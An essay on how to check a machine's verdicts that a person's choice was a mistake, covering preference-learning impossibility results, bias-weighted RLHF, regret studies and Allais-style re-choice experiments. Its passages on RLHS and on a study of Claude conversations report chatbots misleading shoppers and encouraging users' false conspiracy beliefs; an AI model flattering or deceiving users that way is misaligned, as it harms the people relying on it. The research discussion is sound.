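# Testing whether people agree, on reflection, with a machine's verdicts about their mistakes

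## What does it mean for a machine to call a choice a mistake?

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer what people want from what they do. Recommendation systems learn from clicks, and chatbots are trained on people's ratings of their answers. People do not always choose well by their own standards, so a system that learns from choices has to treat some as evidence of what the person wants and discount others. When it discounts a choice, it in effect issues an error verdict, a statement that a particular person's choice was a mistake. Behaviour alone cannot show whether the verdict is right. The natural check is whether the person would agree with it after thinking it over.

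A man on a diet finishes his dinner and orders the chocolate cake. He may value dessert and be choosing well, or he may value his health and be choosing badly because cake within reach tempts him more than it should. Both accounts predict the same order, and watching him for another month may not show which is right. If he orders cake two evenings in three, he may like cake and some variety, or he may resist temptation one night in three. In practice, the accounts differ only in whether a helpful machine should show him the dessert menu or leave it out.

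*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a very similar case. A simulated agent looks for somewhere to eat on a small grid of streets, and over three outings it goes twice to a doughnut shop and once to a vegetarian café. A model that treats every lapse as random noise infers that the agent prefers doughnuts. The paper's model also allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away has its value multiplied by 1/(1 + kd), where k is the agent's impatience. Value falls steeply over the first few steps and more slowly after that, so preferences can flip as a reward comes near. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow (100 against 55), yet $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 (3.44 against 3.23). Such an agent can set out for the café but go into the doughnut shop when it passes it. From the same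 three outings, this model inferred a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. That verdict is weak, but it reverses the first model's, and the two models differ only in the kinds of mistake they allow for.

### One behaviour, many explanations

The dieter's case is an instance of a general result, which Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved by splitting a person into two parts. The reward, R, is a numerical description of what the person values. The planner, p, is the process, good or bad, that turns those values into actions, and it holds all of the person's skill along with all of their biases. Write π for behaviour, meaning everything the person would do in every situation. Then

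p(R) = π

The machine can at best observe the behaviour π, and from it must infer the reward R. But for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. One such planner, p, produces π whatever the reward. With that planner, the dieter would order exactly as he does whether he valued cake or health.

Mindermann and Armstrong list three degenerate pairs of planner and reward that fit any behaviour perfectly. In the first, the man wants nothing and acts by reflex. In the second, he is perfectly rational and his reward gives a point for whatever he does, so he wanted the cake he ordered and also wanted to stub his toe. In the third, he loses a point for whatever he does, and his planner always picks the worst available action.

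The same reversal works on sensible explanations. For any pair (p, R) that seems right for the dieter, we can define −p as the planner that does with a reward whatever p would do with its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is π again. If the evidence fits a man who values his health but has a weak will, it fits equally well a man who wants to ruin his health but is mostly bad at it.

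More data cannot show which of the rewards that fit the person's behavior is the right one, because we already assume the machine knows exactly what the person would do. The machine also has no safe option. Whatever it does on the person's behalf, it falls short under some reward consistent with everything it has observed, by at least half as much as in the worst possible case.

Scientists meet a milder form of this problem whenever they draw a curve through a set of points, and they usually choose the simplest curve that fits. Mindermann and Armstrong's more surprising finding is that simplicity does not help here. They measure a thing's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying p to R produces π, so any pair that fits must contain enough information to regenerate π and cannot be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The degenerate pairs consist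 of the behaviour plus a few short instructions, so their complexity is close to the minimum. A believable account of the dieter is more complex because it has to specify how strongly the sight of cake tempts him, whether the temptation grows when he is tired, and why it is stronger for cake than for cheese.

They argue for the last step, that believable accounts are much more complex than the simplest ones, but do not prove it. The measure of complexity also depends on the choice of programming language, and one could rig a language so that the believable account is a single symbol long. The problem of the reversed reward does not depend on that step, though. In any reasonable language, two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of an account, so (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R), and preferring simple explanations does not distinguish what a person values from its exact opposite.

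### Where the missing assumption comes from

Behaviour alone cannot show which choices are mistakes. A machine also needs what Mindermann and Armstrong call a normative assumption, which says which parts of behaviour express values and which are errors, and which cannot itbe derived from behaviour. Two examples are "people are roughly rational" and "a person who regrets a choice chose badly". People constantly rely on such assumptions when they judge each other, and their judgments often agree. Since the impossibility result applies to human observers as much as to machines, people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation.

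Armstrong's essay *Normative assumptions* gives an example of a normative assumption. In experiments on anchoring, people who have just heard a high but irrelevant number offer more for a product than people who have heard a low one. Almost everyone calls this a bias. Suppose instead that the seller insults one buyer and compliments another, and the insulted buyer offers less. The insult is also irrelevant to the product, but many would call the buyer's reaction reasonable, especially if the exchange is televised. The pattern of behaviour is the same in each case, but people judge it differently because they assume that insults matter to people and random numbers do not. Armstrong concedes that other people and other cultures would draw the line elsewhere.

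Language models look like a convenient source of such views. Their training text is full of people judging one another's errors, in novels, advice columns, court reports and psychology papers. A model trained on it can judge that the dieter gave in to temptation, and give reasons, even though no programmer wrote a rule for that case. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the model draws the missing assumptions from its training text.

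They are still somebody's assumptions. Armstrong makes this point about a simpler proposal, to train a machine on a database of statements that people have labelled as lies or biases. He argues that this is only an indirect way of asking humans again, and that the labellers have biases too. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) raises another doubt, arguing that language models copy human behaviour even where it is a poor guide to preferences, and keep copying a bias when the text explicitly labels it as one. If so, a model might describe an error accurately and still make it.

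### What hangs on the verdict

Error verdicts from language models have already found a use in training other models. Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback: raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer, and the chatbot then trains to earn high scores. The usual method gives every comparison the same weight. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead had a language model estimate, for each comparison, the probability D that the rater's preference reflects a cognitive bias. The weight of the comparison is then

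β = logistic(k(θ − D)), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

θ is the level of suspicion D at which the weight drops to one half, and k sets how sharply it drops. With illustrative values of k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a rating with D = 0.1 gets a weight of logistic(4), about 0.98, and a rating with D = 0.9 gets logistic(−4), about 0.02. Early in training, when the reward model scores both answers alike, a comparison's effect on the model is proportional to its weight, so the second rating counts for about a fiftieth of the first. This is desirable if the second rater was biased. But if the rater meant the choice, the verdict is a false alarm, an error verdict on a choice that was not a mistake, and it removes nearly all the influence of a sincere preference.

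Horter and colleagues actually used harsher settings. On the larger of their two datasets they set k = 30 and θ = 0.40, so a rating with an even chance of being biased keeps a weight of only about 0.05. On the smaller one they set k = 100, which makes the weighting nearly all-or-nothing. D depends only on the question, the answers and which answer the rater picked, so two people who choose the same answer get the same verdict, even if one chose it out of confusion and the other for good reasons of their own.

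The method did well in testing. The test used preference pairs built from two collections of questions designed to provoke biases, one of 205 questions and the other of about 30,000, with the biased answer marked as preferred three times out of four. On the larger collection, a model trained with the variable weights answered correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the same model without any such training and under 2% for models trained with fixed weights. Taking every rating at face value can therefore make a model much less accurate, at least when most of the ratings are wrong. The gains also depended on how well the judging model detected each bias. Accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with fixed weights for the 21 kinds of bias it detected more than 85% of the time, but hardly changed for the four it detected at little better than chance.

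But no rater took part. The biased preferences were simulated, and "correct" meant the answer in the dataset. This hardly matters for some of the questions. A woman cannot be more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, and anyone who sees why will accept the correction. The sunk cost fallacy, also in the smaller collection, is less clearly a mistake, since someone who sits through a dull film after buying an expensive ticket may simply like to finish things. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but say they reinterpret preferences only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. Those experiments give reason to suspect a kind of choice, but Horter and colleagues did not ask any raters whether they agreed that a particular preference of theirs was an error.

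### Mistakes and improvable choices

Economists have worked on this problem for longer, since they too want to infer what is good for people from what people choose. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a decision can go wrong. A person may misunderstand the options or their consequences, as when the dieter believes the cake is sugar-free. He may pursue the wrong objective, giving pleasure more weight than it deserves by his own real standards. Or he may understand the menu and have the right aim but still fail to pick the best option, perhaps because he never considered the fruit on the back page.

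Evidence can settle the first kind fairly directly, by asking the man what he thinks is in the cake. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove that a person has the wrong objective. Their example is the claim that people drink too many sugary drinks because they place too little weight on health. One might show that the drinkers care about health but never think about it, or that they have false beliefs about the risks, but either finding would show a misunderstanding, not a wrong objective. If someone knows all the consequences and still thinks the drink is worth it, no further facts could show that the choice is a mistake.

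This bears on the dieter, who may know well what cake does to him. In the morning he resolves to skip it, and in the evening he orders it. Economists usually call this pattern "present bias", which implies that the evening choice is the mistake. Bernheim, writing alone in 2016, pointed out that the same mathematical model allows the opposite reading, that happiness lies in living for the moment and people over-intellectualise when they plan ahead. Economists can therefore agree completely on how a person chooses and still disagree about which of those choices were mistakes.

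Bernheim also saw that the usual definition of a mistake, a choice contrary to a person's true preferences, is circular. Analysts find mistakes by looking for conflicts with true preferences, but they find true preferences by looking at choices that were not mistakes. He instead calls a choice a mistake if the person understood the options in a way that conflicted with information they had, and would choose another option if they understood correctly. For example, a woman picks a yellow box because she misremembers it as holding bananas, when it holds pears. If she would switch to a red box of apples after looking inside both, her first choice was a mistake. If she prefers pears to apples, it was not a mistake, even though she misremembered.

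That test is clear, but it covers only misunderstandings. Under a broader definition, a choice is a mistake if it served the person's own values worse than another option open to them, given what they could have known. This includes bad choices by people who understood everything. It excludes bad luck, so a dieter who couldn't have known that a salad would cause food poisoning made no mistake in ordering it. The broader definition is harder to apply because it requires some independent evidence of the person's values.

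Bernheim and colleagues call a choice improvable if a planner with the same information, full knowledge of the person's aims and a perfect ability to optimise would have chosen differently. Every mistake is improvable, but some improvable choices are not mistakes. Someone who orders the first decent salad on a twelve-page menu has probably missed a better one, but was still right to stop reading, because reading takes effort. A machine that can compare every dish in an instant will find improvable choices almost everywhere. If it reports them all as mistakes, many of its verdicts will be wrong.

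Bernheim and colleagues consider it worse for a diagnostic test to flag a sound choice as a mistake than to miss a real mistake. When an analyst runs several tests together, one may catch a mistake that another missed, but none restores a sound choice that another has wrongly thrown out. They add that overruling people's free choices calls for a high standard of proof.

### Agreement on reflection

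If a mistake is a failure by the person's own values, the person should have some say in whether they made one. But a dieter is a poor judge of this while he is eating, or just after a persistent chatbot has lectured him. Reflective endorsement is what a person would accept about their own choice after informed, calm and unpressured thought. The idea already appears in instructions for deployed systems. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, describes acceptable reliance on the model as the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". It also warns the model against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. To follow both instructions, a model needs a fair estimate of what the user would endorse.

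Nobody can directly observe what a person would endorse on reflection, because the conditions for such reflection seldom hold. Researchers therefore have to score a machine's error verdicts against a reference standard, which is evidence that stands in for reflective endorsement and may itself be wrong. Four kinds are in common use. The first is later regret, as when a dieter wakes up the next morning and wishes he had skipped the cake. The second is informed re-choice, in which someone explains the relevant facts and arguments to him, or points out an inconsistency in his choices, and lets him order again. The third is self-report, which means asking him outright whether the order was a mistake. The fourth is third-party consensus, which means asking whether other people, told about the diet and the cake, agree that he chose badly.

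## Does later regret show that a choice was a mistake?

If a dieter wakes up wishing he had skipped the cake at dinner, the complaint is his own, and he now knows things he could only guess at when he chose it, such as how good the cake would be and how he would sleep. Regret also involves the same comparison as a verdict that he made a mistake. Psychologists distinguish regret from mere unhappiness because a person who regrets a choice compares it with something else they could have done and judges the other option better.

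People can also regret one choice but not another that looks identical from outside. For *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2025), Guo, Fu and colleagues interviewed a smartphone user who tended to regret opening Facebook to put off a task, but not opening it to take a deliberate break. A log of the phone's activity might look the same both times.

### Saying "I regret it" is also behaviour

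In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong considers regret as a candidate for the missing assumption. A machine would treat people's expressions of regret as true information about what they value. He tests the idea on a toy case in which someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone as a present. They say "I'm happy with my gift" if they get the sword and "I'm unhappy with my gift" if they get the phone. Most people would conclude at once that they wanted the sword.

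The machine needs three numbers to describe what the person values (Armstrong uses four constants, which combine into these):

- a is how much more they value the sword than the phone
- b is how much more they value saying "happy" than "unhappy" once they have the sword
- c is the same for when they have the phone

Any of the three can be negative. The last two are included because speaking is an act, and people say things for many reasons other than that they are true. Suppose there are only two possible planners, p, which always picks the option with the higher reward, and −p, which always picks the lower. If the person follows p, what they say implies that b ≥ 0 and c ≤ 0. If they follow −p, it implies that b ≤ 0 and c ≥ 0. Neither case limits a, because the gift was determined by chance. Without a further assumption, the machine cannot work out which gift the person prefers.

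Adding the assumption that the statements are true gives a ≥ 0, so the person values the sword at least as much as the phone. But two accounts still fit:

p, with a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 and c ≤ 0

−p, with a ≥ 0, b ≤ 0 and c ≥ 0

The second describes someone who wants the sword and wants to lie about it, but lies so badly that the truth always comes out. The assumption settles what the person values but not how competently they act on it, and judging whether they made a mistake depends on both.

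More choices help rule out other explanations. Suppose the person can make the sword more or less likely, and they try to get it. Someone who wants the sword and always does the worst thing available would have tried to avoid it, so −p is ruled out. The remaining alternative is that the person is a hybrid, competent at getting presents but incompetent at talking about them. A hybrid takes longer to describe than a rational person, so if the person's words and actions keep matching in repeated variants of the experiment, the simplest explanation is that they are rational. Simplicity can help here because, once the machine takes regret as true, it can no longer reverse the reward along with the planner.

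Armstrong then partly retracts this, because whether an expression of regret is true depends on the context. The person may be speaking in private, to a beloved but formal relative who has just given them the present, or about a different present. The assumption then becomes "statements of regret are true except in certain situations", and unless someone can specify those situations, the machine must again guess which statements express values and which are noise. Armstrong still thinks the assumption is of some use, since stated regret is often correct.

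He suggests asking people which expressions of regret they consider genuine, and assuming that their answers are right. This would fill in some of the exceptions, but the answers are also behaviour, as are statements of endorsement, even from someone calm and well informed. At some point the machine has to assume that a certain kind of statement is true, and no further statement can prove that assumption. A reader's comment under the essay adds that if a person regretted every choice they made, their regrets would carry no information about their preferences.

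### Bad choices and bad luck

People may sincerely regret a choice that wasn't a mistake. Suppose a man can take either $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. The gamble is worth $240 on average, so he does well to take it unless he particularly dislikes risk. If he takes it, he has a one in five chance of getting nothing, in which case he will probably be sorry. This is outcome regret, sorrow that things turned out badly. Only decision regret, the judgment that he chose badly given what he knew, suggests a mistake, but people find it hard to tell the two apart.

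Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave this bet and others like it to 40 people, who rated the quality of the thinking behind each choice from −30 to 30. The instructions said that a fair roulette wheel settled every gamble and that the chooser had no more relevant information than the rater. Taking the gamble got an average rating of 7.5 when it won and −6.5 when it lost. Taking the safe $200 averaged 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. Individual ratings varied widely, but the pattern held in all eight pairs of cases.

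In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 20 students rated medical decisions. In one case, a man with heart pain could have an operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the doctor's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet the seven still gave higher ratings to decisions that turned out well. Four of the eight wrongly believed they had ignored the outcomes.

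In the original experiment, each student rated both versions of a case, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect of outcomes look smaller. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people online, comparing separate groups who read about different outcomes. The effect was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. It appeared even among people who said outcomes should not count.

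In these experiments people judged strangers. Someone looking back on their own choice can draw on their memory of what they knew at the time, but that memory is unreliable too. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), Fischhoff gave people descriptions of events and asked how likely various outcomes had been. People who had learned what happened thought it had been more likely than people who had not, even when he asked them to answer as they would have without knowing. They were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had affected their answers.

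Whether a choice was a mistake depends on what the person could have known at the time, and hindsight bias distorts later judgments of that. A woman whose investment fails may remember warning signs that seemed unimportant when she invested. She then judges her decision more harshly, both because she now thinks the failure was foreseeable and simply because it happened.

Outcomes are still some evidence, as Baron and Hershey point out, because a judge who doesn't know the odds the chooser faced can reasonably take a bad result as a sign that they were poor. But when the judge knows the odds, the result shouldn't change the judgment. If people who lose a bet regret it and people who win the same bet don't, luck explains the difference.

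### Approval before and after the facts

Despite these biases, a rating given in hindsight can be much more informative than one given on the spot. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a customer who rates a shopping chatbot at the end of a chat. The customer has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot's own claims have shaped that prediction. Training on such ratings therefore rewards the chatbot for raising the customer's hopes. The paper's method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, simulates what the customer buys and what happens next before collecting the rating. In training, a language model simulated both the customer and the world.

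Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of the same small model on 200 people, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given after simulated outcomes. Each participant received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. The researchers counted returns as regret.

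| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the facts | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the facts | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |

True utility is −1 if the buyer's product fails the requirement and 0 if they buy nothing. If the product is suitable, true utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. The two chatbots differed little in their first ratings but clearly in their second ratings and returns. For the model trained on immediate ratings, people's initial satisfaction did not correlate significantly with their true utility.

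Still, most of the buyers who sent their televisions back had probably not made a mistake. The chatbot told them the set had 8K resolution, they had no other way to check, and buying it was sensible on that evidence. Their regret shows that the chatbot served them badly. A verdict that the buyers had made a mistake would have been a false alarm, even though they wished they had chosen differently.

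The purchase was also easy to judge in hindsight. The experimenters supplied the requirement, so nobody had to work out what they really wanted. One fact was enough to show whether the purchase met that requirement, whereas the dieter has no such fact to discover about the cake.

### When to ask

What people regret also depends on how long ago they made the choice. The best-known finding, from Gilovich and Medvec's *The Experience of Regret* (1995), is that in the short term people are more troubled by things they did, and in the long term by things they failed to do. Kivetz and Keinan, in *Repenting Hyperopia* (2006), found a related pattern in choices between self-denial and pleasure. Guilt about indulgence fades with time and the feeling of having missed out grows, so people come to regret some of their prudent choices.

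Both findings suggest a problem for checking verdicts about the dieter. The next morning, he regrets the cake. At seventy, he may hardly remember it and may instead regret the birthdays when he turned cake down. A model's verdict that ordering the cake was a mistake would match the first regret and conflict with the second, although nothing about the dinner has changed.

A person's early and later views of a choice can both be biased, though the later one takes in more of his life. Guilt about an indulgence may fade just because he has forgotten the stomach ache that followed, and he can easily imagine the pleasures he missed without their drawbacks. Soon after the indulgence, the discomfort is fresh and the benefit of having enjoyed himself is already in the past. Regret that he feels at both times is better evidence of a mistake than regret at only one, though few studies last long enough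 to measure both.

### What people regret on their phones

Studies of phone use measure regret within minutes or hours, so they mostly capture short-term regret. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) followed 21 people, mostly undergraduates, for a week. When participants closed a social media app, they used a survey on their phone to rate their regret from 1 to 7 and report whether they had spent more or less time than they intended. The researchers collected data on 1,445 sessions, half of them shorter than 90 seconds.

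Regret depended more on the gap between intended and actual use than on the length of the session. In separate regression models, the coefficient was 0.76 for the gap and 0.36 for length. When both were in the same model, the coefficient for the gap was 0.72, but the one for length fell to 0.18. Someone who planned to spend an hour online may therefore not regret doing so. Sessions between midnight and ten in the morning also brought more regret, even after accounting for their length, perhaps because they competed with sleep.

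This looks more like decision regret than sorrow about bad luck, because the person is comparing what they did with what they had meant to do. But Ahmed and colleagues did not record people's intentions before the session. People reported the gap between intention and action in the same survey as the regret, afterward, and someone who already feels bad about scrolling may conclude that they had meant to stop sooner.

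Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by asking 17 people why they were opening an app before they used it. Every evening, the participants looked through screenshots of their sessions and rated their agreement with the statement "I feel regret about this phone use session". They were most likely to regret sessions that they had begun with no specific goal. When they opened a social media app to communicate with someone, they ended up mainly doing something else more than 60% of the time. They regretted sessions in which they drifted from their original purpose only slightly more than those in which they did not, a weaker effect than Ahmed and colleagues' figures might suggest.

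The study also used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, to sort 34,313 screenshots of phone use into seven kinds of activity, such as private messaging or viewing recommended posts. Its labels matched the researchers' consensus on 79% of a test sample, after they dropped the app X because its feeds were hard to tell apart. All the judgments of regret came from the participants, who most often regretted viewing recommended posts and comments. The researchers didn't ask them to separate a bad decision from a bad result, so their ratings may mix the two.

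Ahmed and colleagues tried to predict which sessions a person would regret more than they usually did, using only information available before each session began. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen regretted session above a randomly chosen other one, so guessing scores 0.5. When the model had learned from a person's earlier ratings, it averaged 0.73 with phone data and 0.74 with smartwatch readings added. For people new to the model, the scores were between 0.54 and 0.57.

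Even the higher scores may overstate how well the model predicts regret. The researchers split each person's sessions at random, so the model could be trained and tested on sessions from the same day. The day of the week and the previous day's screen time were among the most useful inputs, and in a one-week study they come close to identifying the date. The model may therefore have partly learned which days had more regretted sessions. The results for new people are close to chance, so without data on what someone regrets, the model's predictions provide little basis for telling them, before they open an app, that they are about to make a mistake.

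### Mistakes that nobody regrets

Regret about following a chatbot's advice is hard to study because users seldom come back to report it, though they do act on the advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest source of evidence on what happened afterwards. The researchers used language models to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, from one week in December 2025, for signs that users had acted against their own values. They found such signs in 0.018% of the conversations, or about 270. In one group of around 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that the AI had written or coached. Many regretted it immediately,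 with remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

These users were often writing after a quarrel or a rejection, so some of their regret may have been outcome regret. The complaint "it wasn't me" is different, because it would apply even if the message had worked. But the study cannot show that regret is a reliable sign of a mistake, because it treats expressions of regret as evidence that someone acted against their values without testing that assumption. Sharma and colleagues expect their figure to be too low, because it includes only people who voiced their regret in the same conversation.

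Another group of about 50 users came to believe elaborate falsehoods, such as conspiracies against them, with the AI's encouragement. Some ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most said they still believed the falsehoods and expressed no regret. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the share of positive ratings was higher than average when people adopted false beliefs, but much lower than average when they acted against their values. If later regret were the only standard, users who recognised the harm would count as having made a mistake, but users who were still deceived would not.

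A chatbot trained to avoid regret may keep confirming a person's false belief, which may prevent the regret without preventing the mistake. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong warns that regret has to be balanced against other assumptions, or the result will be a machine that only minimises regret.

People can also talk themselves out of regret. After a difficult choice, they tend to think better of the option they took and worse of the one they gave up. The dieter may decide that the cake was a reward for a hard week. He may be right, but he would have a motive to think so even if he were wrong.

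A harder case arises when someone is glad for good reasons, but the choice itself created those reasons. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Harman discusses a teenage girl who decides to have a baby now instead of waiting until she can give a child a better start. Years later she loves her son and can't wish that he had never been born, so she is glad that she didn't wait. Harman argues that her gladness is reasonable but doesn't show that she chose well. It comes from loving a child who exists only because of that choice. If she had waited, she would probably have loved a different child and been glad that she waited.

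One reply is that her gladness should still count for something. Her son is real, and to ignore him is to judge her life by the values she held before he was born. It is a separate question whether values formed by an experience may overrule earlier ones, but her gladness can be evidence that she chose well even by her earlier values. Perhaps she had always wanted a family and had underestimated how well she would cope. To find out, one would have to ask how she would have felt if she had waited. If she would have been just as glad, her gladness now is no evidence about which choice was better, but if she would have had a lasting regret, it is some evidence that she chose well.

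## Do people change their choice when they understand it better?

Researchers can't observe how someone's life would have gone if they had chosen differently, but they can offer the same person many smaller choices twice, with an explanation in between. The first choice was a mistake by the person's own standards if they choose differently the second time, but not if they understand the explanation and choose the same thing again. Bernheim's fruit boxes are a simple example of this informed re-choice.

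Re-choice has an advantage over regret because people can choose again before finding out how their first choice turned out, so luck cannot influence the second one. Researchers can also pay people according to what they choose, which gives them a reason to be sincere. But a changed choice shows that the first was a mistake only if nothing except the person's understanding changed in between. An explanation can also embarrass people, tire them or persuade them without improving their understanding.

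Most experiments that ask people to choose again use lotteries, because the screen can show every prize and probability, leaving no hidden facts to discover. Economic theory also provides rules that choices between lotteries should obey, and textbooks often treat breaking one as an error.

### The Allais problem

The most famous violation dates from a 1952 conference in Paris, where the French economist Maurice Allais put two questions to Leonard Savage, an American statistician who was developing a theory of rational choice. In the version Savage later published, the prize depends on which of 100 numbered tickets is drawn.

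| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

People choose first between gambles 1 and 2, then between gambles 3 and 4. Many take gamble 1, which makes them rich for certain. They also take gamble 4, because a 10% chance of $2,500,000 looks better than an 11% chance of $500,000. Savage made the same choices.

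The table shows why this is odd. On tickets 12 to 100, gambles 1 and 2 pay the same, and so do gambles 3 and 4, so those tickets give no reason to prefer either gamble in a pair. On the other eleven tickets, gamble 1 pays the same as gamble 3, and gamble 2 pays the same as gamble 4. Someone who prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2 should therefore prefer gamble 3 to gamble 4. Savage called the rule behind this argument the sure-thing principle, and it is closely related to what economists call independence.

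Expected utility theory, which Savage defended, gives the same result. It values a gamble by averaging the values of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Write u for the value of a prize and set u($0) = 0. Preferring gamble 1 to gamble 2 means that

u($500,000) > 0.10 u($2,500,000) + 0.89 u($500,000)

and therefore that 0.11 u($500,000) > 0.10 u($2,500,000). Preferring gamble 4 to gamble 3 means exactly the opposite. No way of valuing money fits both answers, however cautious the person is.

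After drawing up the table, Savage decided he preferred gamble 3 after all, and wrote "I have corrected an error". Allais thought the original answers were reasonable. Someone who takes gamble 2 and gets ticket 1 has given up a guaranteed fortune and will know it, whereas someone who takes gamble 4 and wins nothing would probably have won nothing with gamble 3 either. If people care about that difference, the two questions are not really alike, and Savage's original answers were not a mistake.

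### What happens when people hear the arguments

Savage was revising his answers in favour of his own theory, so other people's revisions are more informative. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) describes an early study from 1968, in which MacCrimmon had business executives make choices, read arguments for and against several rules, and then discuss them with him for about half an hour. Most of the executives' choices ended up following the rules, but later researchers worried that MacCrimmon might have steered them.

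In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, Slovic and Tversky (1974) used written arguments instead. They gave 29 people an Allais problem, showed them an argument for the answers they had not given, and asked again. The most common pattern was still to break Savage's axiom. In a second experiment, people read an argument for each side before choosing. Participants found the argument against the axiom more convincing, yet most of them followed the axiom in the Allais problem. How convincing people find an argument therefore doesn't reliably predict what they will do after reading it.

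The first experiment was small and used imaginary money. Humphrey and Kruse repeated it in 2024 with 147 people and real payments. At first, 60 people broke the rule and 87 followed it. Those who had broken it read Savage's argument, those who had followed it read Allais's, and then everyone chose again. This time, 32 of the 60 who had broken the rule followed it, and 33 of the 87 who had followed it broke it, so the number of people breaking the rule went from 60 to 61.

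If every switch corrected a mistake, then 32 people were wrong to break the rule and 33 were wrong to follow it. Both could be true, since people may follow a rule by accident, but each person had heard only the argument against their own answer. In a separate experiment, Kruse showed some people one argument and others both, and found no difference in how often they switched. So people were probably not just obeying the only advice they had, though that doesn't show that their second answers were better.

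The arguments changed which violations people made but not the overall rate of violations, so a model based only on that rate would not detect the change. Before reading the arguments, the people who broke the rule were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern (gambles 1 and 4) and the reverse (gambles 2 and 3), for which nobody seems to have a good argument. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violations followed Allais's pattern. Many people who had broken the rule for no apparent reason stopped doing so, while others began to break it after reading a reason to.

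### Choosing the rule before the lottery

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tried to avoid making the experimenter an advocate. They asked 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted to follow, and later showed them where their choices had broken those rules.

In the first stage, each participant considered 18 rules, shown as patterns of coloured circles. Each circle stood for an unspecified lottery with prizes between $0 and $30. Under one rule, transitivity, someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C. Participants could select a rule or leave it. If a roll of the dice made transitivity the rule that counted for payment, participants would choose between A and B and between B and C. For those who had selected the rule, A would then be chosen over C automatically, while the others would make that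 last choice themselves. Since people generally dislike having their choices made for them, selecting a rule is a fairly strong sign of approval.

Six of the rules were standard, and six were control rules that each stated the opposite of a standard rule. For example, the control for transitivity says that someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose C over A. The remaining six were meaningless fillers that made the opposites harder to spot. Nielsen and Rehbeck included the control rules because people might select a rule to please the experimenter, to avoid making a decision, or because they are confused. Those reasons apply equally to a rule and its opposite, so if people select the standard rules much more often, they must be responding to what the rules say.

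In the second stage, participants made 33 choices between lotteries. The researchers had picked these choices because people often broke the rules on them in earlier experiments. In the third stage, participants saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had selected, with a neutrally worded explanation that the rule implied a different choice. They could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing. Both original and revised answers could count for payment, and participants learned the outcomes of their lotteries only at the end.

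Participants selected the standard rules about 85% of the time and the control rules about 10%. But wanting to follow a rule did not help them follow it. People who had selected a rule broke it in 30% of the relevant choices, compared with 24% for people who had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

| What people did about a conflict | Standard rules (468 conflicts) | Control rules (124 conflicts) |
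|---|---|---|
| Changed their lottery choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict as it was | 37% | 33% |
| Did both, or made changes that still broke the rule | 3% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as mistaken lottery choices and the 13% as mistaken choices of rule. The 13% matters because people who see what a rule implies may decide that they were wrong to choose it.

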